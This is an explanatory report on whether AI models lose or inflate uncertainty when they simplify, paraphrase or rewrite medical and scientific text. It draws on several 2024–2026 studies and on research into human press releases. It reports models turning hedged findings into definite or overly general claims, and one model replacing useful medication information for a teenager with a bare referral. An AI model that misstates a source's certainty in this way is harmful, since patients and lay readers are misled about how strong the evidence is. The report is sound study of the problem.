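# Does simplifying an explanation for lay readers make an AI drop its uncertainty?

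## What does it mean for an explanation to drop its uncertainty?

People often ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to make a text easier to read. A patient might paste in a radiology report, or a student might want a journal article in ordinary English. Specialists fill that kind of writing with qualifications: a shadow on a scan *could* be fluid, a drug worked *in this group of patients*, nobody has yet tested it in children. A simple version has to leave something out, and qualifications are tempting to cut because the sentence still reads well without them.

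*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models reword scientific and medical sentences, includes a small example. A radiologist had written that the outline of a patient's heart "appears top normal in size". A model turned this into "The heart is a normal size." The word "appears" showed that the radiologist was giving an impression from an image, and "top normal" put the heart at the upper end of the normal range. The new sentence may well be true, but it leaves out both qualifications, which the radiologist thought worth writing down.

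People dropped uncertainty from explanations long before machines did. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) describes the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, later found no deliberate distortion, but it found that the dossier's writers had left out, or not made clear enough, the uncertainty expressed in the original intelligence assessments.

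### Uncertain about what?

Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish the people who assess an uncertainty from the people who communicate it. A model that simplifies a pasted article has only the second role. The uncertainty is about the evidence because, say, the trial was small or the patients knew which treatment they were taking. If the model answers a question without the article, there is a second kind of uncertainty, because the model may get the trial's result wrong. "The trial was small, so the benefit may not be real" expresses the first kind, and "I may have this trial mixed up with another" expresses the second. Either kind can be present without the other, since a model can report a weak finding accurately or get a strong one wrong.

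Some phrases fit only one of these doubts. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), a paper on hedging in models' answers, includes among its examples "to the best of my recollection" and "my tentative answer is", which concern the speaker's own knowledge. "Probably" fits either doubt, and the reader of a chatbot's answer often can't tell which one it expresses.

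Van der Bles and colleagues call uncertainty in the evidence direct when it concerns the fact or number itself, and indirect when it concerns the quality of the underlying knowledge. If you flip a fair coin and cover it, the chance of heads is a half, and your uncertainty about how it landed is direct. If you suspect that a trickster supplied the coin, you also have indirect uncertainty, because you doubt the half itself. In medicine, GRADE ratings, which run from high to very low certainty, express indirect uncertainty. Mixing up the strength of the evidence with the size of an effect causes confusion. For example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence of a link to cancer is about equally strong for both, not because they are equally dangerous.

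*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) draws a related distinction between the likelihood of an event and the uncertainty around that likelihood. If large trials have established that a drug gives one patient in ten a headache, the "might" in "you might get a headache" reflects a well-known risk, not weak evidence.

### The forms it takes in a text

The most familiar expression of uncertainty is the hedge, a word or phrase such as "may", "suggests" or "probably" that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the term to the linguist George Lakoff, who in 1973 applied it both to words that make things "fuzzier" and to words that make them less fuzzy. Researchers who study language models often use it only for words that weaken a claim.

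Hedges affect expressed certainty, which is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Readers can treat a sentence without a hedge as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people difficult trivia questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, using phrases common in the output of 2023 models. Participants relied on confident openings nearly 90 percent of the time, and on plain ones, such as "The answer is", about as often. When the opening was hedged, they mostly chose to look the answer up.

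Counting hedges gives only a rough measure of expressed certainty. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021), trained annotators rated about 1,500 scientific findings by how certain they sounded. The number of hedges correlated with the ratings at 0.55, which leaves about 70 percent of the variation unexplained. For example, the sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" in their data is plainly uncertain but contains no hedge.

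That sentence comes close to a known unknown, a question that the writer says the evidence does not answer. Boguslav, Salem and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and classifying goals for scientific knowledge*, call these "statements of ignorance" and point out that they need no hedging. For example, "The exact molecular function of SEPW1 protein is unknown to date" is a flat assertion. A rewriter could therefore keep every "may" in an article and still lose a statement like this. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, an audit of chatbots' advice on giving up smoking, cite a known unknown that matters in practice. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues guidance on preventive care, finds the evidence insufficient to weigh the benefits and harms of treatments to help children and adolescents quit.

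An explanation can also lose its numbers and ranges. Van der Bles and colleagues rank nine ways to express direct uncertainty, from a full probability distribution, through ranges, verbal qualifiers and a bare admission of doubt, down to silence and outright denial. Simplifying usually means moving down this list, though how far is a choice. "Between 0.1 and 3.5 fewer headache days a month" can become "anywhere from almost none to three and a half" with little loss. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes a system for simplifying medical text that goes further. Its prompt instructs GPT-4o-mini, an older small OpenAI model, to delete confidence intervals (the ranges around an estimate), risk ratios and p-values, but to keep participant counts and percentages. The designers drew their examples from the plain-language summaries of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews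 medical research. In this system, the model drops numerical uncertainty because it was instructed to.

A scope limit states whom or what a finding covers, such as the patients, the dose or the period. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* distinguishes two ways a writer can drop a scope limit. The writer can generalize from 100 American smokers to all smokers, or can describe an all-male sample as "smokers", so that the reader never learns it included only men.

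Removing a claim's limits and putting its verb in the present tense usually produces a generic, a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Statins reduce cardiovascular events." A generic can refer to some, most or all members of the category, and in the paper's survey, lay readers took such sentences to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did.

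Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) give an example from a real summary in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. The conclusion of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, was limited to two weekly doses, a period of 26 weeks and a comparison with placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group. Peters and Chin-Yee add that the over-broad summaries they studied often contained hedges such as "suggests" and "may", so checking only for hedges would have missed many of them.

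The last form is attribution to a source. Attributing a claim to one trial tells a reader how much evidence stands behind it. But attribution can also lend a finding authority. Belem and colleagues noticed that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", which have this effect, in newspaper-style rewrites.

### One sentence, five rewrites

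Suppose a journal article contains this sentence about lorvadine, an invented drug:

> In a 12-week randomised trial of 84 adults with chronic migraine, daily prophylactic lorvadine may have reduced headache frequency.

| What happens to the uncertainty | Simplified sentence |
|---|---|
| The hedge stays | In a three-month study of 84 adults who often get migraines, taking lorvadine every day may have led to fewer headaches. |
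| The hedge goes | In a three-month study of 84 adults who often get migraines, taking lorvadine every day led to fewer headaches. |
| The scope limit goes | Taking lorvadine every day may have led to fewer headaches in people who get migraines. |
| The claim becomes a generic | Lorvadine prevents migraines. |
| A redirect takes the place of the uncertainty | Lorvadine is a medicine for people who often get migraines. Ask your doctor whether it could help you. |

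Keeping the hedge adds only two short words, "may have". Removing them would hardly change a readability grade, which uses sentence length and syllable counts to estimate the school grade a reader needs. A model can therefore write plain English without cutting them.

The version without its scope limit still sounds cautious, but a fifteen-year-old, or someone who expects to take the drug for years, cannot tell from it that the trial didn't cover their case. The generic version drops the most: the hedge, the sample, the duration and the past tense. It also turns "fewer headaches" into a claim that the drug prevents headaches.

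An explanation can also drop its uncertainty by replacing a hedge with a redirect, which is advice to ask a doctor, parent or other authority. A redirect sounds responsible and contains no overconfident claim, but readers can't learn from it how strong the evidence is. "Ask your doctor" is equally good advice about a drug with one small trial behind it and a drug with fifty large ones. A redirect does no harm when it is added to the hedge.

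Yousefi and colleagues report that when a user claimed to be a 16-year-old smoker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested talking to "a trusted adult" and did not name the approved medicines. An answer that kept the uncertainty could have named them and explained that the evidence at that age is insufficient. The audit tracks redirects separately, but its "hedge count" includes both hedging phrases and phrases that defer to an authority, so a rise in that count could mean more doubt or just more referrals.

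### True, calibrated, faithful

A summary can fail to preserve the certainty expressed in its source even when its claim is true and the model that wrote it is well calibrated. Suppose an article says that lorvadine "may" reduce headaches, and a model's summary says that it "almost certainly" does. Larger trials later confirm the effect, so the summary's claim was true. Suppose also that the model has written "almost certainly" in a thousand summaries and that 950 of those claims have held up. The model is then well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its statements turn out to be right. The summary still misreports the article, because a reader would think the article had made a much stronger claim.

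A faithful summary of an overconfident article will be overconfident too. Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the source text and did not assess whether the original conclusions were warranted. That is reasonable, since someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the article's authors claimed. But Belem and colleagues count any shift in expressed certainty, up or down, as distortion, so a model that toned down an overstated abstract would score worse on their measure than one that copied the overstatement.

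Researchers disagree about what a calibrated phrase should match. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues list definitions that compare a model's wording with its internal confidence, and another based on whether the wording lets a reader make well-calibrated predictions. Neither approach compares the wording with a source text, so a good score on either doesn't show whether a simplification kept the original's uncertainty.

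### Simplifying, shortening and changing genre

Asking for plain words often brings other changes too. Most simple versions are shorter, and shortening by itself removes hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that condensing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal hedges increased by a smaller amount in some conditions. Compressing a text differs from simplifying it, which can make it longer, as when "prophylactic" becomes "taken every day to stop headaches before they start".

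Genre can also affect how certain an explanation sounds. Belem and colleagues asked models to rewrite findings as a New York Times journalist would. Such a sentence may be easier to read than the original, but it also takes on features of news writing, such as firm verbs. If it sounds more certain than the source, the cause may be the newspaper style rather than the simpler vocabulary.

### Three comparisons

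The most direct test is to compare a simplified text with its source and judge which sounds more certain. This shows whether the level of certainty changed and in which direction, but not whether simplifying caused the change, because the same model might have dropped the same hedge in any rewrite.

Comparing the simplified text with a plain paraphrase better isolates the effect of simplifying. The same model rewrites the same sentence twice, once in easy words and once in merely different words. Any consistent difference in certainty can be attributed to simplifying only if the instructions are otherwise the same, and they often aren't. In Belem and colleagues' radiology experiment, the instruction to simplify also told the model to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation, while the instruction to paraphrase asked for one sentence and little more. If the simplified sentences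 turn out more faithful, the extra safeguards may be the reason.

To study people who type a question with no document attached, whom neither design covers, researchers put the same question to a model as a lay reader and as an expert. This method is closest to everyday use and catches omissions that a rewriting test would miss, since the model chooses what to mention. Its results are also the hardest to interpret. The two answers may contain different claims, so a longer one can contain more hedges without expressing more uncertainty about any single point. The readers may also differ in more than expertise. Yousefi and colleagues' personas include a 16-year-old who has moved from vaping to cigarettes and a 40-year-old lung specialist who has smoked in secret for years, and the researchers decline to attribute differences between such users to age or expertise alone. Some differences are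 appropriate, because a teenager and an adult should not always get the same medical advice. A cleaner experiment would keep the user fixed, vary only whether they ask for plain words, and score the claims that appear in both answers.

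## Does rewriting a text in plain words make a model sound more certain?

In the spring of 2026, Belem and colleagues gave five language models 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and asked them to simplify each one and, separately, to paraphrase it. Simplifying made some sentences sound more certain than the radiologist had been, but for four of the five models it changed the level of certainty less often than paraphrasing did. The biggest changes came from a different request, to rewrite scientific findings as a New York Times journalist would.

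### Measuring a change in certainty

The measure starts from a notional score, c, for how certain a text sounds, running from 0 to 1. For a source sentence and its rewrite, the difference is

> δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means inflation and a negative δ means deflation. The rate of certainty distortion (CD) is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero:

> CD = (pairs with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (all pairs)

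CD is the rate at which certainty rises plus the rate at which it falls. It counts a slight shift the same as a drastic one and doesn't distinguish rises from falls. A model that made half its sentences more certain and the other half less certain would have a CD of 100 percent but no bias towards certainty.

Belem and colleagues compare confidence without computing c, which can't be read directly from a text. They ask another model, GPT-5.4 mini, which of two texts presents its main finding more confidently. They label the texts "Text A" and "Text B" to hide which one is the original. The judge model writes out its reasoning, then picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". It then repeats the comparison with the texts swapped, because models tend to favour the text in a particular position. If the two answers agree on the direction but not the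 strength, the researchers use the weaker one. If the answers contradict each other, they set the pair aside as inconsistent, which happened with 7 to 13 percent of the science paraphrases and 10 to 18 percent of the news rewrites, depending on the model.

To test whether the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, assesses certainty as people do, the researchers recruited American adults with at least an undergraduate degree. After quality checks 129 remained, and each compared 20 of 240 pairs. Agreement among them was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers therefore compared each person with the average of the others, and did the same for the judge. The judge's rank correlation with that average was 0.47, against 0.34 for a typical annotator. GPT-5.4 mini is thus a better guide to the average reader than one reader picked at random, though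 the average is itself imprecise because people disagreed so much.

The annotators in this check saw scientific findings next to paraphrases or news versions of them, but no simplified radiology sentences. To use the judge's verdicts on simplification, we have to assume that it works as well on those sentences.

### Why the older classifiers missed rises

Two research groups had already built tools for scoring certainty. Pei and Jurgens trained a small language model to label a finding as certain or uncertain on six aspects, including probability, extent and framing. Wuehrl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, paired 1,600 findings with reports of them in the news or on Twitter. Experts labelled the pairs for certainty, strength of causal claim, generality and sensationalism. The models that Wuehrl and colleagues tested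 had difficulty detecting such distortions, even with those labels to learn from. Wuehrl and colleagues' certainty classifier was not public, so Belem and colleagues trained their own version on the data. It picked the correct one of three certainty levels 61 percent of the time.

Both kinds of classifier score one text at a time. To test them, Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro edit 400 scientific findings, changing only a few words so that each finding sounded more certain, less certain or about the same. The classifiers' scores dropped clearly when the edit made a finding sound less certain, but the typical score hardly changed when the edit made it sound more certain.

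One example explains why. The original finding "suggested" that the liver plays an important part in a disease, and a Pei and Jurgens classifier already scored its certainty at 0.997 out of 1. The edited version said the findings "strongly support" the idea, and scored 0.999. If "suggested" already scores close to the maximum, a stronger word can barely raise the score.

Comparing the two texts side by side works much better. In samples of 100 pairs, GPT-5.4 mini got the direction right for 99 of the less certain versions and 91 of the more certain ones. It was worse at recognising when certainty hadn't changed. Of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it called 62 ties, gave contradictory answers on 25, and reported a rise in nine and a fall in four. These results come from an early version of the judge's instructions that allowed only three answers, and the researchers often disagreed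 about whether these pairs were really equal. Still, the results suggest that a distortion rate of around 10 percent could be largely noise, with false rises slightly more common than false falls.

### Simplifying against paraphrasing

The study used two sets of English sentences. The first was 397 scientific findings from SPICED, a collection that matches research papers with news coverage. The second was the 800 radiology sentences from MIMIC-CXR, a public database of chest X-ray reports. The researchers chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained an expression such as "suggests" or "compatible with", so tentative sentences may be more common in the sample than in a real report.

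The models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific findings as news and the radiology sentences in simpler language. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty differed from the source.

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
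| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Averaged over the five models, simplifying changed the certainty of 21 percent of radiology sentences, and paraphrasing changed 30 percent. GPT-5.4 nano's rate was half as high for simplifying as for paraphrasing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate was 2.5 points higher for simplifying, a difference that could easily be chance on 800 sentences. Unlike simplifying, news rewriting raised the average rate, from 51 percent for paraphrases of the same findings to 64 percent.

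In the radiology columns, simplified text did no worse than paraphrased text at preserving uncertainty, which is evidence against the idea that a model has to give up caution to write simply. A model that simplifies "may represent interstitial edema" has to change or explain "interstitial edema" but can keep "may", whereas a model that paraphrases has a reason to replace "may" too. The paraphrasing instruction for the scientific findings even told models to "avoid copying phrases from the provided text". The radiology instruction did not, which may partly explain why the science paraphrases drifted so much more.

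But the comparison is uneven, because only the instruction to simplify included safeguards against changing the content, and broadly similar instructions reduced distortion when the researchers added them to the science tasks. The instruction to simplify also asked for "simpler and clearer language" without mentioning a patient. Someone who pastes in a scan report and types "explain this to me like I'm twelve" includes no safeguards and pushes much harder for simplicity. This experiment can't rule out that such a request would produce worse results than those in either radiology column.

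The news instruction had no safeguards either. Newspaper readers are also lay readers, so the news column is arguably more worrying for them, although newspaper style may explain part of the result. According to the same judge, human journalists' versions of the findings differed from the source in only 23.9 percent of cases, though the journalists wrote under quite different conditions.

### Up or down?

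A model can have a high CD without being overconfident. Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model that the researchers also tested, changed the certainty of 55.7 percent of findings when it rewrote them as news. It raised certainty in 31.7 percent of all findings and lowered it in the other 24.0 percent, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1 and a net difference of only 7.7 percentage points.

The five smaller models in most cases raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific findings, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often. On radiology, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it, 19.9 percent against 12.3 percent.

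Those radiology figures average paraphrasing and simplifying together, which hides the number this report's question turns on. For three models it is possible to get it back by subtraction, because Belem and colleagues give the rises for radiology paraphrases separately when they discuss model size. Certainty rose in 20.8 percent of GPT-5.4 nano's paraphrases, and the average for the two tasks was 14.4 percent. The figure for simplification must therefore be 2 × 14.4 − 20.8, or 8.0 percent. The same sum for the other two models gives this:

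| Model | Paraphrased: rose / fell (%) | Simplified: rose / fell (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.8 / 5.0 | 8.0 / 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.9 / 9.2 | 12.1 / 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.8 / 9.5 | 16.2 / 10.6 |

On balance, simplifying made these models sound more certain, with 1.5 to 1.8 rises for every fall. For GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised certainty less often than paraphrasing did, and the ratio of rises to falls was also lower. GPT-5.4 nano's simplification figures are close to the nine rises and four falls that the early judge reported among pairs that weren't supposed to differ, so they aren't enough to conclude that this model inflates certainty when it simplifies.

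The researchers re-scored the simplified sentences with the classifier they had trained on the data from Wuehrl and colleagues. It detected far fewer changes in certainty, between 3 and 6 percent, but rises outnumbered falls for every model. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 5.8 percent of sentences rose and 0.6 percent fell. The classifier's scores also supported the finding that simplifying changed certainty less than paraphrasing did, for all five models except Gemini. The excess of rises is some evidence of a real effect, because the classifier tends to miss rises. But it also sometimes scores plain wording as more certain when it isn't. One radiologist wrote "Underlying consolidation would be difficult to exclude." A model turned this into "It is hard to rule out lung consolidation that is not seen on imaging." The rewrite keeps the doubt, yet the classifier scored it as a change from uncertain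 to certain. GPT-5.4 mini scored it as very slightly less certain, which seems about right.

The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, also makes mistakes. Another radiologist warned that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude on this study", which became "difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid" in the rewrite. It is hard to see why the judge marked the rewrite as clearly more certain.

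Most of the published examples are easier to agree with:

| Task and model | Source | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Science paraphrase, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "We show that this single meal had an overall and long-lasting impact." | "Our analysis proves that a single meal had a widespread and long-term impact." |
| Science paraphrase, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects on abdominal fat" | The regimen "significantly reduced abdominal fat" |
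| News, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | How strongly a cell's pores repel water "is correlated with activation properties" | Altering this "directly dictates how they open and close" |
| News, Claude Haiku 4.5 | The "remarkable efficacy" of a drug delivery system | The system "shows promise against ovarian cancer" |
| Radiology, model not named | A cloudy patch "concerning for pneumonia" | A cloudy patch "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia" |

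The rewrite in the pore example turns a correlation into a cause, which is a larger error than dropping a "may". In the ovarian cancer example, Claude Haiku 4.5 instead made the text more cautious by toning down a boast and adding that the test took place in a chicken egg model. Many readers would call that an improvement, but it still counts towards CD.

The judge considered most of these shifts in news rewriting slight. When the researchers counted only the pairs that the judge called "clearly" different, the distortion rate fell from between 44 and 75 percent to between 4 and 16 percent. Four of the five models still had more rises than falls in certainty.

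The models were most likely to add certainty to tentative sentences. When Belem and colleagues ranked the sources by how certain they sounded, four of the models raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the least certain scientific findings but lowered it for only 10 to 35 percent of the most certain ones. Some of this is unavoidable, since the certainty of a very tentative sentence has more room to rise than to fall. But the certainty of a very confident sentence has more room to fall, and it did so much less often. The pattern in radiology was similar but milder, as certainty rose in 25 to 30 percent of the uncertain sentences and fell in fewer than 16 percent of the certain ones. The averages therefore understate how often a patient with an ambiguous scan would read an explanation that sounds more certain than the original report.

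### Larger models

Four of the five models in the main experiment are small, and the fifth, Llama 3.3, is old. Because of cost, the researchers ran larger versions on only two tasks, news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. The falls below are the total minus the rises.

| Model | News: changed (%) | News: rose / fell | Radiology paraphrase: changed (%) | Radiology paraphrase: rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
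| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 23.2 / 21.1 | 25.8 | 20.8 / 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5 | 15.1 / 24.4 | 11.1 | 9.8 / 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 / 31.0 | 19.0 | 16.2 / 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 / 25.2 | 29.1 | 19.9 / 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 40.1 / 26.7 | 27.0 | 11.4 / 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 / 24.0 | 27.4 | 17.4 / 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 / 26.7 | 24.3 | 14.8 / 9.5 |
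| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 / 19.6 | 18.6 | 15.5 / 3.1 |

Belem and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to distort less but that none is free of the problem. In the Claude family, the improvement on news comes almost entirely from fewer rises in certainty, while falls stay at about a quarter of the sentences. GPT-5.4's total does not improve, but on news its falls outnumber its rises by two to one. On radiology, the same model raises certainty almost six times as often as it lowers it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the reverse, with more rises on news and more falls on radiology. A general bias towards certainty describes the small models reasonably well, but the direction of the larger models' errors depends on the model and the kind of text.

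GPT-5.4 mini was the judge and also has the lowest rates in the table, which looks suspicious. The researchers checked the GPT results with their classifier and got the same ranking. On news, the classifier's results, like the judge's, show that GPT-5.4 mini deflates more often than it inflates (16.4 percent against 10.8).

The table has no column for simplification, the task most directly relevant to the question, and the largest models have no score on it. The experiments ended in May 2026, so the stronger models released since then have no scores on any task.

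### Rewriting the rewrite

Text often passes through a model more than once. A hospital system might summarise a report, a doctor's assistant might condense the summary into a message, and the patient might ask a chatbot what the message means. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original.

With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round of paraphrasing, but radiology sentences kept getting more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of them more certain than the original after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. Over the same rounds, the share of sentences less certain than the original stayed flat, and it was below 15 percent for every model except Llama 3.3 70B.

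Radiology sentences that had become more certain than their source tended to stay that way, while those that had become less certain were more likely to switch direction later. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became effusions that "may be present" and then "are present". Each change looks small, so someone checking each version only against the one before it could approve them all. Radiology sentences may be more prone to this because they contained 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, about three times as many as the scientific findings.

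When a model repeatedly simplified its own text, the text also gradually sounded more certain. These chains are less realistic, though, because few people simplify an already simple text four more times.

### Whole documents

Real requests usually involve a whole report or article, so Belem and colleagues repeated the experiment with longer texts. The models paraphrased 500 academic abstracts or summarised them in one sentence, and paraphrased or simplified the complete findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. This time the instruction to simplify described the reader as a patient with no medical background. It also forbade reassurance and recommendations, so a model could not make up for a missing hedge by redirecting the reader.

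The rates were much lower. On the abstracts, the five models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of claims, and they raised it three to eleven times as often as they lowered it. (The paper gives a ratio of 12.3 for Llama 3.3 70B, but the rates it reports for that model give a ratio of about 3.5.) On the X-ray reports, the models changed only 2 to 5 percent.

The 2 to 5 percent rate is not reassuring. The document judge compares each statement in the rewrite with its counterpart in the source, so it misses any caveat that the model left out entirely. Many statements in an X-ray report are also routine, such as a note that the lungs are clear, and these lower the rate. No one has compared this judge with human readers. The researchers tested it on 160 pairs with known differences, but they also used those pairs to improve its instructions, so they call the test quality control, not validation.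 They did not run this test on the version of the judge for academic abstracts.

A second study, *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), counted differently and found far more lost uncertainty. Du, Lu and Qu searched 1,200 hospital notes, radiology reports and pathology reports for phrases that qualify a diagnosis, and sorted the 9,184 they found into five levels: definitely absent ("no evidence of"), probable ("likely"), possible ("may"), indeterminate ("unclear") and under investigation ("rule out"). Three models, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then either summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it in plain language for the patient. Given only a basic instruction, the models kept the original level less than half the time and turned roughly two in five of the phrases into definite statements.

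The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Du and colleagues favoured documents with many levels of uncertainty and counted only the phrases that express it, while the other study's denominator includes every routine sentence. Du and colleagues' figure is closer to what a patient with an unclear diagnosis would want to know. It is also rougher, because they used word-matching rules to find the phrases, and two reviewers with medical training found those rules right about 82 percent of the time. Nor does it isolate the effect of plain language, because the overall figures combine the patient versions with the clinicians' summaries, which were under heavy pressure to be short, and the study had no ordinary paraphrase to compare them with.

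Automated judges may also miss more in long texts than in single sentences. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one small change in each of 80 short passages, for example "exactly 1.5 percent" where the source had "roughly". In a second version of each passage, another model also reworded everything around the planted sentence. Four models then judged whether the passages still meant the same as the source. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages with only the planted change, and 60 of 77 when the surrounding text was reworded too. Qwen 3.8 27B's wrong approvals rose from 1 of 78 to 27 of 78.

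A short checklist telling the models to look at qualifications, frequency and scope nearly solved the problem for three of the four, which approved at most one altered passage each. Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80. The judge in the certainty study is closer to the checklist condition than to the one without it, because it is told to assess confidence specifically. This weakness probably doesn't affect its single-sentence results. It is more likely to affect the document figures, and if the judge missed any changes, the true rates are higher than reported.

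Kaliutau's experiment used a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, to reword texts in "plain, fluent, professional prose", with instructions to keep every factual claim and qualification. A review of 24 of its rewrites found a possible change of meaning beyond the planted one in 20. The instructions were apparently not enough to preserve the meaning, though some of the changes may not involve certainty, and professional prose is different from an explanation for a patient.

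## Do AI summaries overstate research findings more than human ones?

Press officers and journalists often overstate research when they rewrite it for the public. In 2011, a third of press releases from leading British universities about correlational health research contained a stronger causal claim than the journal article did. Peters and Chin-Yee found that AI summaries of medical articles were far more likely to contain a broad claim than human summaries of the same articles. But the human writers were specialists writing for other experts, so the study doesn't show how a model compares with a person explaining research to a lay reader.

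### Press releases and news stories

The press release figure comes from *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014). Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 releases with the articles they announced and with 668 news stories that followed. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than the article's, causal claims drawn from a correlation, and claims about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations. They graded causal claims on a seven-step scale, where "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low, "might increase" is higher, and "increases" is at the top. They counted a release as exaggerated if its main claim ranked above anything in the article's abstract or discussion, so dropping a "might" could count as exaggeration.

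| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated (%) | News stories that exaggerated when the release did (%) | News stories that exaggerated when the release didn't (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40 | 58 | 17 |
| Cause from correlation | 33 | 81 | 18 |
| Animals to humans | 36 | 86 | 10 |

Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but most of it was already in the press releases. The study is observational, so part of the link between exaggeration in press releases and in news stories may exist because press officers and journalists are tempted to exaggerate the same findings.

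*Lost in Translation?* (Brechman, Lee and Cappella, 2009) compared 23 press releases about the genetics of cancer, smoking and obesity with 71 news stories. It found no clear trend towards more deterministic claims in the news stories. The press releases already lacked qualifying details and used phrases such as "fat gene". Belem and colleagues nonetheless cite this study, among others, for their estimate that the media inflate about 30 percent of scientific findings.

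Human rates also change with the source and the year, so there is no fixed human rate against which to judge a model. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the British study with 348 university press releases from 2014 and 2015, and found that 27 percent of the releases about correlational research overstated the causal claim. News stories again followed the releases closely on causal claims and animal research, but not on advice. The advice coding may have been too crude. A journalist who reports that chocolate might lower the risk of a disease, and then warns readers not to eat too much of it, would be counted as exaggerating if the research article gave no advice. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported that press releases had improved.

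Journals exaggerate less than universities in their press releases. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) studied 534 press releases from journals such as the Lancet and Nature, and found that 21 percent of those about correlational research overstated the causal claim. They suggest that some of this happens unintentionally when writers try to use simpler, more direct language and shorter sentences. People suspect the same of AI explanations, but Sumner and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

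They did trace what happens to caveats, pooling the university and journal releases. Only about one release in seven had a caveat for its advice or its causal claim. When a release had a caveat about cause, 46 percent of the resulting news stories had one too, compared with 10 percent when it didn't. The figures for advice were 47 and 8.5 percent. Releases with caveats didn't get significantly less coverage, so press officers seem to have little to lose by including them.

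Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, with 312 press releases from nine press offices. In about half of the releases, chosen at random, they tried to include a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. Such a sentence appeared in 15 percent of the news stories about these releases and 10 percent of the stories about the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was weak because press offices could refuse the sentence and some of the other releases already had a similar one. When Adams and colleagues instead grouped the releases by whether they contained such a sentence, it appeared in 20 percent of the stories about releases that had it and in none of the stories about those that didn't, but this comparison was no longer randomised.

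Journalists pass on some of the caveats they receive and seldom add their own. A journalist who works only from the press release may never see a caveat that the press officer cut. A model that summarises the article has the caveat in its input, so the model is responsible if its summary leaves the caveat out.

### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

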